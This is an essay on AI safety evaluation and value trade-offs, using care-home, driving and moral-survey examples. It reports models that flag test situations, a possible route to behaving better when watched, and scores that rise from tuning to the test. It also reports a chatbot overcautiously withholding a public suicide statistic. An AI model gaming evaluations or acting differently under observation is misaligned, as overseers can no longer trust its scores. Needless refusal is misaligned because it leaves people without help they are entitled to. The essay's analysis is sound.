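Testers can often measure rare harms with fewer tests by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis. If a chatbot handles 3,000 simulated crises without a failure, it probably mishandles a crisis in fewer than one in a million conversations. Showing this with ordinary conversations would take three million of them. The method depends on realistic simulations and on an accurate estimate of how often crises occur. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can change its estimates significantly.

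A low failure rate can still mean many failures in a large service. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among ten million weekly users, that would be 15,000 people. If the chatbot failed one in 1,000 of them, 15 people a week would get a bad reply at a dangerous moment.

### Harms that build up slowly

Running more short trials does not help measure slow harms, because an effect that takes six months to develop cannot appear in 3,000 one-hour sessions. Rismani and colleagues found no paper that discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy or emissions over time.

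Some developers now test for risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the underlying rates, so the share of safe replies could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The tests look for signs of an acute crisis, so they would not detect someone slowly withdrawing from her friends.

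People also become lonely without an AI assistant, so "no failures" is the wrong criterion for loneliness. Suppose 10% of older people who live alone become lonelier over six months without a home assistant, and having one raises this to 12%. Researchers would have to follow about 3,800 people with the device and 3,800 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could get a fair comparison group by randomly choosing half of its early customers to receive the device six months later. This would delay some sales, but the company would learn more about the device's effect on loneliness than it could from any number of test conversations.

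### When developers tune a system to the test

If developers train a system to do well on a measure, its score can rise while the harm remains. OpenAI uses its guides both to teach its models and to track their performance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows uneven gains between August and October 2025. Scores rose steeply for mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had only just added to its standard safety tests, while the score for threatening harassment rose only from 0.65 to 0.71. The model may have become better at helping people or at writing what the guides reward. The clinicians' ratings suggest that at least part of the gain is real, though the clinicians came from the same network of experts that helped write ideal replies.

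A system may also detect that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots, and in 14% of the hazardous episodes where the model's reasoning was available, that reasoning identified the situation as a possible test. A model that is more careful during tests would look safer than it is, though this result does not prove that the models behaved differently as a result of detecting a test.

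Companies can reduce these risks by keeping some test cases secret from the people who train the system, and by approving the system with a different measure from the one used to improve it. They should also measure the harm itself whenever they can. If developers trained Ilse's assistant to suggest calling a friend in every other reply, it would probably score well on tests for emotional reliance, but Ilse might ignore the suggestions and see less of her neighbour than before. The company would find this out only if the staff who phone her after six months asked whom she had seen that week.

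## How should human safety be weighed against other values?

A care home that locks its front door at night protects residents from traffic but takes away some of their freedom. Its manager has to decide how to balance their safety against their freedom.

Walter, a hypothetical care home resident, has dementia and likes to walk at night. The home's front door opens onto a busy street. The manager can leave the door open at all hours, let Walter out but alert a carer, or lock the door from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. All the numbers in this table are invented.

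| Design | Serious injuries a year per 100 residents like Walter | Safety score | Freedom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| Alert a carer | 2 | 80 | 70 |
| Locked at night | 1 | 90 | 20 |

The safety score is 100 minus ten points per injury. For the freedom score, residents and relatives rated each design from 0 to 100 on how much it lets a person go where he wants. The alert scores 70 for freedom because the carer who catches up with Walter often talks him into coming back. No design is best on both scores, so the manager needs a way to decide.

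### Why safety might come first

Many people would put safety first because other goods depend on it. Walter cannot enjoy his walks or see his grandchildren if a lorry kills him. A safety need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not he wants it.

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, base their definition of harm on needs. They call a need absolute if the one who has it has no power to give it up. A hunger striker can refuse food but cannot stop needing it. People can also be wrong about what they need, and a tree needs water without having any opinion on the matter. On this account, someone harms a person if their conduct does either of these things:

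- It causes or prolongs damage to the person that removes or weakens a power to meet her needs, or stops that power from developing.
- It causes or prolongs conditions around her that interfere with such powers. For people, this includes interfering with their capacity to judge what is just and to form a view of what makes a life good.

Under this definition, harm doesn't depend on comparing a person with how she was before or would have been otherwise. Someone who stops an ambulance from reaching a patient harms him by prolonging his injury, even if he is no worse than he was an hour ago. A mild, fleeting pain is bad but need not be a harm, because it may leave all the person's powers intact. Designers can separate a safety need from a preference by asking which power the person would lose. Walter can no longer walk or wash himself if he breaks his hip, but he only has to wait if the door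 opens slowly.

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, bring needs into risk assessment. They follow the philosopher Soran Reader, who held that our most basic needs are conditions of our being and that important values arise from them. Trust matters, for example, because people need attachments to others. Emotions such as compassion can alert an assessor to a value that the figures leave out. A carer who feels sorry for a man rattling a locked door has noticed something that an injury count would miss. Because emotions can be biased, Danielsen and Roeser want people to examine them critically before acting on them.

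### Freedom is also a need

Neither account supports putting physical safety above everything else. Danielsen and Roeser's examples of fundamental needs include "critical autonomy" as well as physical health. McLeod and colleagues think captivity typically harms a zoo jaguar because it can no longer hunt, even though it probably eats more regularly than a wild one. A home that feeds Walter well but locks him in may harm him in a similar way. If so, he has needs on both sides, and "safety first" does not settle which should take priority.

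The account is less clear about a resident who sleeps through the night. McLeod and colleagues say that laws restricting an ethnic group's movement disrespect even people who would never have left their villages, but that disrespect is not harm. By that example, the lock does not harm the sleeper, but by the second part of their definition it might, since she could not go out if she tried. The home has a reason against the lock either way, because McLeod and colleagues accept that people can wrong someone without harming them. They also treat harm as only one reason for restricting liberty, and one that other reasons can outweigh.

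People also accept danger for good reasons. A woman of 80 may keep cycling, although a fall could kill her, because that is how she visits her friends. She understands the risk and bears most of it herself. Walter's case is harder because he may not understand the risk at three in the morning, and a driver who swerves to avoid him may hit someone else. The home could ask new residents, while they can still judge, how much danger they would later accept to be able to go out.

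### Priorities, limits and weights

If the manager gives safety strict priority, she chooses the design with the fewest injuries and considers freedom only to break a tie. She therefore locks the door, and would do so even if it prevented only one injury in a thousand years. Few people would accept that trade in their own homes. Applied consistently, the rule would forbid almost every activity. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) points out that a self-driving car has to accept some risk of collision, because otherwise it would not move at all, which is known as the "freezing robot problem".

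Chatbots can freeze too, as Gemini did when it withheld a public statistic on suicide in the RAND study mentioned earlier. Refusing may not even be the safe choice. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and ten of them intend to take an overdose. If the chatbot refuses everyone, and 20 of the other 9,990 guess the dose and take too much, the refusals have caused more overdoses than they could have prevented. Even a developer who cares only about safety therefore has to count the harm that refusals cause.

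Another way to decide is to set a minimum level for each value. The home might allow at most three serious injuries a year per 100 residents and require a freedom score of at least 50. Only the alert meets both limits. Nobody has to say how much freedom an injury is worth, and a tester can check each limit separately. But the result depends on the limits. If the home allows only 1.5 injuries, no design passes. If it allows seven, the open door and the alert both pass, and the manager needs another rule to choose between them.

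A limit can also hide a disagreement about whom it protects. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with arrest photos and got false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. A higher threshold would reduce false matches, but it would not settle whether the software should meet the expectations of Amazon's customers or those of people whom the police might wrongly stop.

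The manager could instead use a weighted sum. She gives safety a weight between 0 and 1 and freedom the remainder, then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The harm-averse objective discussed earlier is also a weighted sum, with λ as the weight on harm.

| Weight on safety | Always open | Alert a carer | Locked at night | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 49.4 | Open |
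| 0.44 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 50.8 | Alert |
| 0.82 | 50.8 | 78.2 | 77.4 | Alert |
| 0.85 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | Locked |

The alert is the preferred design for weights between about 0.43 and 0.83, so people who disagree considerably about the weights may still agree on the design. Near either end of that range, a change of 0.02 or 0.03 alters the choice, and nobody can defend a weight to that precision.

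The scale matters as much as the weight. Suppose the manager takes off 15 points per injury instead of ten. With a weight of 0.40 on safety, the open door wins by 76 to 74 on the old scale, but the alert wins by 70 to 64 on the new one. Neither deduction is more correct than the other. Danielsen and Roeser criticize analyses that put a value on each year of healthy life for the same reason, since a different value can reverse the conclusion.

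The philosopher Ruth Chang, on whom Dobbe and colleagues draw, would doubt that a correct weight always exists. At a weight of about 0.43, the open door and the alert score the same. If they were equally good, any small improvement to either, such as a gentler alarm tone, should settle the choice. But Walter's family may still find it just as hard. In that case the designs are what Chang calls "on a par", very different in kind but similar in overall value. She thinks people then have to commit to one option. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that numerical thresholds alone cannot settle such choices, and that the people affected need ways to object throughout a system's development. The home would therefore have to decide what kind of place it wants to be, and residents should be able to object.

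All these calculations assume that carers respond to the alert. The safety scientist Erik Hollnagel observed that people rarely have enough time, staff or information, so they constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency. In KANBrief's *Conflicting values* (2022), the ethicist Jaana Hallamaa compares this trade-off with the one between safety and usability in AI systems. Designers need both but apparently cannot maximise both, and safety should count for more as the risks grow. She offers this as a way to recognise conflicts, without claiming that it resolves them.

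In Walter's home, 12 alerts a night at ten minutes each would take up two hours of a carer's shift. After a few weeks, the carer might glance at the camera instead of walking to the door. If injuries with the alert then rose from two to four, its safety score would drop to 60, and it would score highest overall only for weights between 0.60 and 0.625. Four injuries would also exceed the limit of three. The manager should therefore find out how carers respond to alerts after a few weeks before arguing about weights.

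### A car that shares out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues combined several of these rules in software that plans a self-driving car's path. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate is based on American crash data and depends on the speeds and masses of both parties and the angle and point of impact. It uses a separate formula for pedestrians and cyclists, and leaves out age and gender.

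The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk as long as another is available. For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the acceptable paths, it picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is acceptable, only risk counts, so safety gets strict priority in an emergency. The cost of risk is itself a weighted sum:

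J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk to road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence.
- J_R is a deduction for risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.
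- The w's are weights.

This example compares three ways of passing a cyclist, using invented risks per 100,000 manoeuvres. J_M and J_R are assumed to be the same for all three, so only the average and the difference matter.

| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wide | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
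| Close and fast | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the planner takes the wide path, which protects the cyclist although the total risk is higher. Many people would welcome this result. The planner would pass close only if the weight on the average were more than six times the weight on the difference. But if the wide path is blocked, equal weights make the planner choose the close, fast path over the slower close one. The faster path is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist, and it is chosen only because the two risks are closer together. To prevent this with two road users, the weight on the average has to be more than twice the weight on the difference.

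Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the equal-weight planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, and similar risks for the car. But in the accidents that occurred in the simulation, other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm as with the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. They may be right, but the experiment then shows only that the planner distributed estimated risk more fairly, and it remains unclear whether fewer people would get hurt.

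They did not test the deduction for responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They also did not set the final weights or the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should decide.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, cite a published comment that some of the planner's principles are out of context and can contradict each other. They themselves criticize the planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. A car may detect another driver clearly while in his blind spot, so he can predict the car's next move far less well than the car can predict his. They also say the planner ignores how the same crash can hurt one party more than the other. This last criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula accounts for both parties' masses and treats cyclists separately.

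Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk (selfish), the risk to others as they would perceive it (altruistic), or the average of the two. Compared with the selfish setting, the average setting raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in considerably more danger, often without making others much safer than the average setting did. Strict priority can thus work badly even when it favours other people. These results come from simulated traffic that did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were.

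### Can a ranking avoid trade-offs?

VBE takes another approach. Spiekermann and Winkler write that core values are not pitted against each other or treated as trade-offs. Instead, executives and stakeholder representatives rank them by their importance to the organisation, using seven criteria from IEEE 7000:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system benefits society and does no unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
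3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities in the light of their own principles.
4. It keeps to any ethical principles it has already declared.
5. It can make the priorities part of its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes account of existing ethical guidelines.

Some of these criteria can eliminate a design. If the home wants the lock only to save a night carer's wages, it is using Walter as a means to save money. But none of the seven can be used to decide whether safety or freedom should come first, and a sincere manager could endorse either order.

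If the higher-ranked value always wins, the ranking amounts to strict priority. The home leaves the door open and accepts six injuries if the stakeholders rank freedom first, and locks the door if they rank safety first. It never chooses the alert, because the alert is not the best option for either value.

The ranking could also guide where the team spends its time and money first, with requirements set for both values. This is closer to how VBE works. The home might require that Walter can leave at any hour and that a carer reaches him within two minutes. But someone has to choose that time limit. One minute would be safer, but would need more staff and give Walter less time to himself. Ten minutes would give him time for a proper walk, but also more time to reach the road. The limit still trades safety against freedom, and fewer people will notice the trade-off in a number than in an open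 argument about the two values. The team should therefore record in the Value Register why it chose two minutes and what it gave up.

Refusing to speak of trade-offs still has some use, because a manager who accepts from the start that safety requires giving up some freedom may stop looking for a design that serves both.

Letting stakeholders rank the designs does not avoid the problem either. Walter prefers the open door, then the alert, then the lock. His daughter prefers the alert, then the lock, then the open door. The night manager, who is short of staff, prefers the lock, then the open door, then the alert. If each has one vote, the open door beats the alert by two to one, the alert beats the lock, and the lock beats the open door, so the winner depends on which pair they vote on first. The vote also gives the night manager as much say as Walter, although only Walter would live behind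 the door.

### Redesigning the conflict away

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to choose between safety and another value. After the attacks of September 2001, airports began to install full-body scanners, some of which showed passengers' bodies in intimate detail. *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) recounts that people briefly thought they had to choose between privacy and security. Then a manufacturer offered a scanner that showed the passenger as a stick figure, so staff could see where to search without seeing the body.

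That scanner resolved the conflict between the two values everyone was discussing but left a third unprotected. Passengers still had to stand with their hands up and legs apart, like suspects. Spiekermann argues that this posture offended their dignity and that a European competitor saw a business opportunity. The competitor built a scanner that lets people keep their hands down, and by 2021 she had the impression that more European airports were choosing it.

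The case is good evidence that an apparent conflict may come from a particular design. It is weaker evidence that the conflict disappeared, because Spiekermann does not compare how well the scanners detect weapons. She also cites a 2015 news report that American airport security had missed fake weapons and explosives in 96% of covert tests. If the scanners were that poor, passengers were giving up privacy for very little security, and a new display would not make the scanners more effective. The stick figure also protects privacy only on the screen. As Spiekermann notes, few passengers would be satisfied if the airport sold the detailed images behind it.

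Walter's home could lock the street door and leave another door open, day and night, to a walled garden with a path back to the house. Suppose this design causes 1.5 injuries a year per 100 residents and scores 85 for freedom. Its safety score on the original scale is also 85, so its weighted total is 85 whatever the weights. It scores higher than the alert at every weight, and higher than all three original designs for any weight on safety between 0.25 and about 0.93. Far fewer people would now disagree about the choice. Someone who gives safety strict priority would still prefer the lock, and so would a home that allows only one injury. The garden also won't satisfy Walter if he wants to go to the bus stop where he used to meet his wife.

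Philosophers call it "moral overload" when someone has more obligations than they can meet. *What Do We Have to Lose?* gives the example of a man who believes he ought to join a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. In 2012 Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel applied the idea to engineering. They argued that new technology can let people meet obligations that they previously could not meet together, which gives engineers a moral reason to innovate.

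Some solutions don't require an invention. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that many moral conflicts result from earlier bad decisions. For example, governments that had cut healthcare budgets faced harsher choices once the virus arrived. The care home may be in a similar position. The alert might work as planned with a second carer at night, so the manager should ask why the home has only one before she buys a lock.

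If she can't afford a carer and has no space for a garden, she may have to lock the door after all. The home will then have an unfulfilled duty to Walter, which philosophers call a moral residue. It could still respond to that duty by having a carer walk with him to the bus stop every evening before ten. The door could also record how often he tries the handle at night, and the manager would have to look at that number whenever she reviews the lock.

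## How close should a system's decisions stay to human moral judgements?

In a hypothetical case, a care home resident tells the home's robot that she fell during the night. She says she is unhurt and asks it not to tell the nurse, who might stop her going out alone. The home's contract requires the robot's decisions to "stay close to human moral judgements", so the manager asks 100 residents, relatives and carers what the robot should do. Sixty say it should tell the nurse, and 40 say it should keep the secret. The manufacturer still doesn't know what to build, because the requirement can mean at least four things.

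### Four readings of the requirement

On the simplest reading, the system gives the same verdict as most people. The robot therefore tells the nurse, and a tester can check that decision against the survey. But the system goes against the 40 people in the minority every time the situation comes up, however good their reasons are.

On a looser reading, the system must stay within the range of verdicts that people defend. The robot may tell the nurse about the fall or keep it secret, but it may not announce it at breakfast. This approach suits questions on which thoughtful people differ, though someone has to decide where the range ends. Counting supporters is only a rough way to decide, because many people may share a prejudice that none of them could justify, and a view that 5% hold may rest on a good argument.

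The requirement could also mean that the system acts for reasons people accept. Suppose two robots both tell the nurse about a fall, one because a head injury can take hours to show and the other because its manufacturer sells data on falls. Their decisions will differ when no buyer wants data on a particular fall. A language model's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons, because the model can produce a plausible justification for a decision that had another cause. Testers learn more by changing one fact at a time. If the robot reports a bump on the head but not a stumble on the carpet, it is probably responding to the risk of injury. If its decision changes when the tester reverses the order of the two options, the decision depends on that order, which nobody would accept as a reason.

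On the last reading, the system acts only inside limits that people have set and leaves hard cases to them. For systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose in *Governance by Glass-Box* to set these limits as a "glass box" of norms about what may go in and come out. In their example, a bank that uses a system to decide on mortgages might agree with stakeholders that using only the personal data the tax agency already holds counts as respecting customers' privacy. An auditor can check this by looking at the inputs.

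Fairness takes more work to define, because a mortgage decision can be fair between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, or over time. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that these also differ in how hard they are to monitor. An auditor can check whether the bank grants every loan below an agreed limit by looking at one application at a time, but needs data on many applications to check whether similar applicants get the same treatment. A crude norm may also forbid acceptable decisions, while a very specific one may stop the system from adapting.

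Someone must still decide the cases that the limits leave open. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) distinguishes four possibilities: a person decides, the surroundings prevent the dilemma (as when a smart road controls the cars on it), the system reasons morally for itself, or it chooses at random. Under the last reading above, a person decides. But in the resident's case, the robot can't ask the nurse whether to keep the secret without revealing it. The home would have to settle the question when the resident moves in, or let her name someone outside the staff whom the robot may consult.

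### What an agreement score rewards

If the robot always tells the nurse, it agrees with a randomly chosen member of the manager's panel 60% of the time, but its behaviour does not reflect the panel's 60–40 split. A robot that copies the split, telling the nurse at random 60% of the time, agrees with a random member only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It also treats like cases differently, so it may disclose one resident's secret and keep her neighbour's when nobody can give either of them a reason for the difference.

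Two randomly chosen people would agree on this question only about 52% of the time, so a robot that follows the majority agrees with people more often than the average person does. If a company advertises its model as closer to human judgement than humans are, that may be only because the model always gives the majority answer.

The choice of measure matters more when there are several questions. Suppose the manager asks two more, on which the majorities are 70% and 95%. The table compares four robots on all three questions. The gap is the average difference between how often the robot gives the majority's verdict and how often people do. In the last column, a verdict counts as within the range if at least 20% of people share it.

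| Robot | Agreement with a random person | Gap from the human split | Verdicts within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the majority | 75% | 25 points | 100% |
| Copies the split at random | 67% | 0 points | 98% |
| Sides with the 40% on the first question | 68% | 32 points | 100% |
| Sides with the 5% on the third question | 45% | 55 points | 67% |

The second robot has the smallest gap, but its agreement is slightly lower than that of the third, which goes against the majority on a question. The fourth is the one that should worry the manager, because one of its verdicts contradicts nearly everyone. This is easy to see with three questions, but in a test of 100 the same verdict would lower the average agreement by only 0.9 points. Testers should therefore look at the individual cases where a system departs from an overwhelming majority, as well as its average.

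They should also account for the panel's small size. With 100 people chosen at random, a result of 60% is compatible with a true figure from about 50 to 70%, so there may hardly be a majority.

Random choice can be fair in other situations. Dignum mentions a medicine dispenser that does not have enough for two patients. If their needs are equal, drawing lots gives each the same chance. Two residents with secrets, by contrast, are not competing for anything. Dignum thinks random choice by a system makes both accountability and responsibility impossible. But the people who decided to use a lottery could still answer for that decision, and they should have to.

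### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do if it cannot avoid killing someone. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, such as the death of the passengers or of some pedestrians. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages by millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

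According to MIT News, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. Among the 491,921 visitors who gave personal details, preferences did not differ markedly by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. They varied more by geography, and the researchers found western, eastern and southern clusters of countries. The tendency to spare the young was stronger in the southern cluster, especially compared with the eastern one. Awad and colleagues also found that differences between countries correlate with their institutions and cultural traits.

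Following the majority is easy when nearly everyone agrees, for instance that a car should hit a cat rather than a child. On age, a manufacturer that follows the majority would have to choose between a worldwide average, which may suit none of the clusters, and a rule that changes at the border. It could instead leave age out, as the path planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does, so that a pedestrian of 80 counts as much as one of eight. Older people would have good reason to prefer that planner, whatever the website's visitors chose.

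The survey also relied on volunteers, so its large number of participants did not make the sample representative. Participants knew for certain who would die, while a real car has only probabilities. They also had no option for saying that a victim's age should not matter.

Researchers have since put such dilemmas to language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares nine preferences of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, among others, with those of people. Its measure, the average marginal component effect, is how much more often someone spares a character with one feature than with the alternative, averaged over the dilemmas' other features. If a model spares pedestrians in 60% of dilemmas and passengers in 40%, the effect is 0.2. Among people, 0.2 could mean that everyone leans slightly towards pedestrians, or that 60% always spare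 them and 40% never do. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one a model has matched.

A more basic question is whether models have stable preferences to compare. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers are highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that the order and presentation of the options had distorted earlier results, and concluded that previous claims about the moral judgements of language models do not hold.

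### A bias towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models directly with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. Dolan (2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Thirteen of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

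In the first kind of dilemma, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. In the second kind, they were more altruistic than people. If the goal is to stay close to human judgements, both differences are defects, but few people would want to make a model more selfish so that it resembles them, except perhaps when it is spending their money. Even then, they would be objecting that the model gives away what isn't its own, which an average of human verdicts doesn't capture.

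A second study, with 474 people, repeated the result and found another bias. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no", so their advice changed when the researchers reworded the question. Both biases also appeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot had both biases. Dolan reports that neither the version before tuning nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had them. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it counts against the assumption that training a model on people's approval brings it closer to their judgement. People rated how good the chatbot's replies seemed rather than saying what they would do themselves. The researchers concluded, as quoted by 404 Media, that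 the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

These models are now several generations old, and two studies from 2026 examine the biases in more detail. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 dilemmas in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a car has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer out of its misery if you ask. In the second, the friend is about to do it and will stop only if you intervene. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end would answer yes to asking and no to intervening, and someone who wants it to live would answer the reverse. A model that answers no both times leaves things as they are, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

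| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

These are five of the eight models tested. A model that answered at random would choose the same outcome in both versions half the time, and the smallest model in the table did so less often than that. Within each of the three families Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model chose double inaction less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it least often of all, but it often acted in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

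The percentages overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which five philosophers simulated by a language model took opposite sides. On these dilemmas, the eight models chose double inaction about 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. No people took part, so the study measures the models' consistency but not how close their decisions are to human judgements.

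Double inaction also isn't always a bias. A person might refuse both to order the deer's death and to overrule a friend who has decided to end its suffering. Many people think causing a harm is worse than allowing it, and a system that treats the two differently may be acting for a reason they accept. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better. For the care robot, the two versions would be "Should the robot tell the nurse?" and "The robot's log goes to the nurse at seven. Should it hold back the entry about the fall?" If the robot answers no to both, whether it reveals the fall depends on how someone set up the log, and the resident would be right to find that arbitrary.

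Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias. Asking the model to state a moral principle before answering made it choose the same outcome more often, but it also increased the share of double action, so the instruction did not simply remove the bias. Asking for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it made double inaction more common. The researchers suggest that a model that has already answered may go on to justify its answer.

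### When the wording decides

A model has no good reason to prefer the word "no" in moral judgements, though it may have one to prefer inaction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several effects that an ordinary yes-or-no question mixes together. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

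On Huang's scale, 0 means that a feature of the question has no effect, and 1 or −1 is the strongest possible pull. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off scored −0.91 when he reversed the question. A pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" and one of −0.21 towards the option printed last explain the whole effect. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But a test with neutral labels showed a pull of 0.42 towards the answer that affirmed what the question asked, which a tester who only reversed the question would have missed.

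A company could unintentionally inflate a model's agreement with human judgement by the way it writes the test questions. A model that answers "no" to everything agrees with the majority only on questions that most people answer with "no". If the company rewrote the questions, the model's agreement would rise or fall even though the model had not changed.

Huang also found that it works better to let the models write their decisions in their own words. Of these replies, 97.5% contained a clear choice, and two judge models from different families agreed on how to classify 99.3% of them. The results correlated strongly (typically 0.87) with ratings the models had given on a numerical scale. The models therefore have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, which testers can find by avoiding yes-or-no questions, although a stable position can be far from what people think. The positions may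 also be less stable on unfamiliar dilemmas, because the ones tested are well known and may be in the models' training data.

Another choice of method can hide behaviour that a home wants. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies. Sometimes a model declined, saying that it had no moral preferences, and the researchers told it to choose an option because they needed an answer to compare. But if the requirement is to leave hard cases to people, declining may have been the right response, and a good test would count it.

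### Do people want a machine to act as a person would?

Cheung and colleagues compared models with people on what a person should do, whereas participants in the Moral Machine experiment judged what a car should do. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, explicitly distinguish these two questions. People may think they ought to do one thing and want an AI system in the same position to do another, so a company that wants its system to stay close to human judgement has to know which question it is asking.

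Some evidence suggests that people judge machines differently from humans. Aliman and Kester cite a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people considered crashes of self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes of human-driven cars, whatever the cause. They also cite work by Bigman and colleagues, who found that people's moral judgements of artificial agents depend partly on how intentional and how human the agents seem. People might therefore judge a robot with a friendly face differently from a plain white box that makes the same decision.

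*A moral Turing test* examined written justifications of moral judgements. Participants often struggled to tell whether a person or a language model had written them. In more complex scenarios, they tended to prefer the model's judgements. But they agreed more with justifications they believed to be human, whatever the real source.

There can be good reasons to treat a crash by a self-driving car as more serious than one by a human driver, because the same software fault may be in every car on the road, while a person's mistake is limited to that driver. It is harder to justify agreeing less with an identical argument because a machine wrote it. A requirement for closeness should take account of the first kind of difference but not the second. A survey of verdicts can't separate them, so the manager would also have to ask people for their reasons.

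She could start with an experiment in which half of a new panel reads that a night nurse kept the resident's secret, and the other half that the robot did. Suppose that 50% approve of the nurse's decision and 30% of the robot's. If people explain that the nurse could see how the resident was walking, the robot should meet a stricter rule, at least until it can assess a limp. If they say only that a machine should not keep secrets, the manager has learned something about their trust in the robot, but less about what the robot ought to do.

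### What closeness protects

People can usually foresee what someone who shares their moral outlook will do. A nurse who knows that the robot's decisions roughly match those her colleagues would make can plan her round without checking each one. This is a good reason to keep the robot's decisions close to human moral judgements where people agree. Where they are split 60 to 40, their views don't help her predict what the robot will do. A written rule on display would serve her better, because it can make the robot's decisions predictable even if most residents would not have chosen it.

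Staying close to human moral judgements can also make a system's power more legitimate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about what is valuable. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not convince everyone else by evidence and argument. If that person built the theory into a powerful system, people who disagreed would have to live by values they reject, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination.

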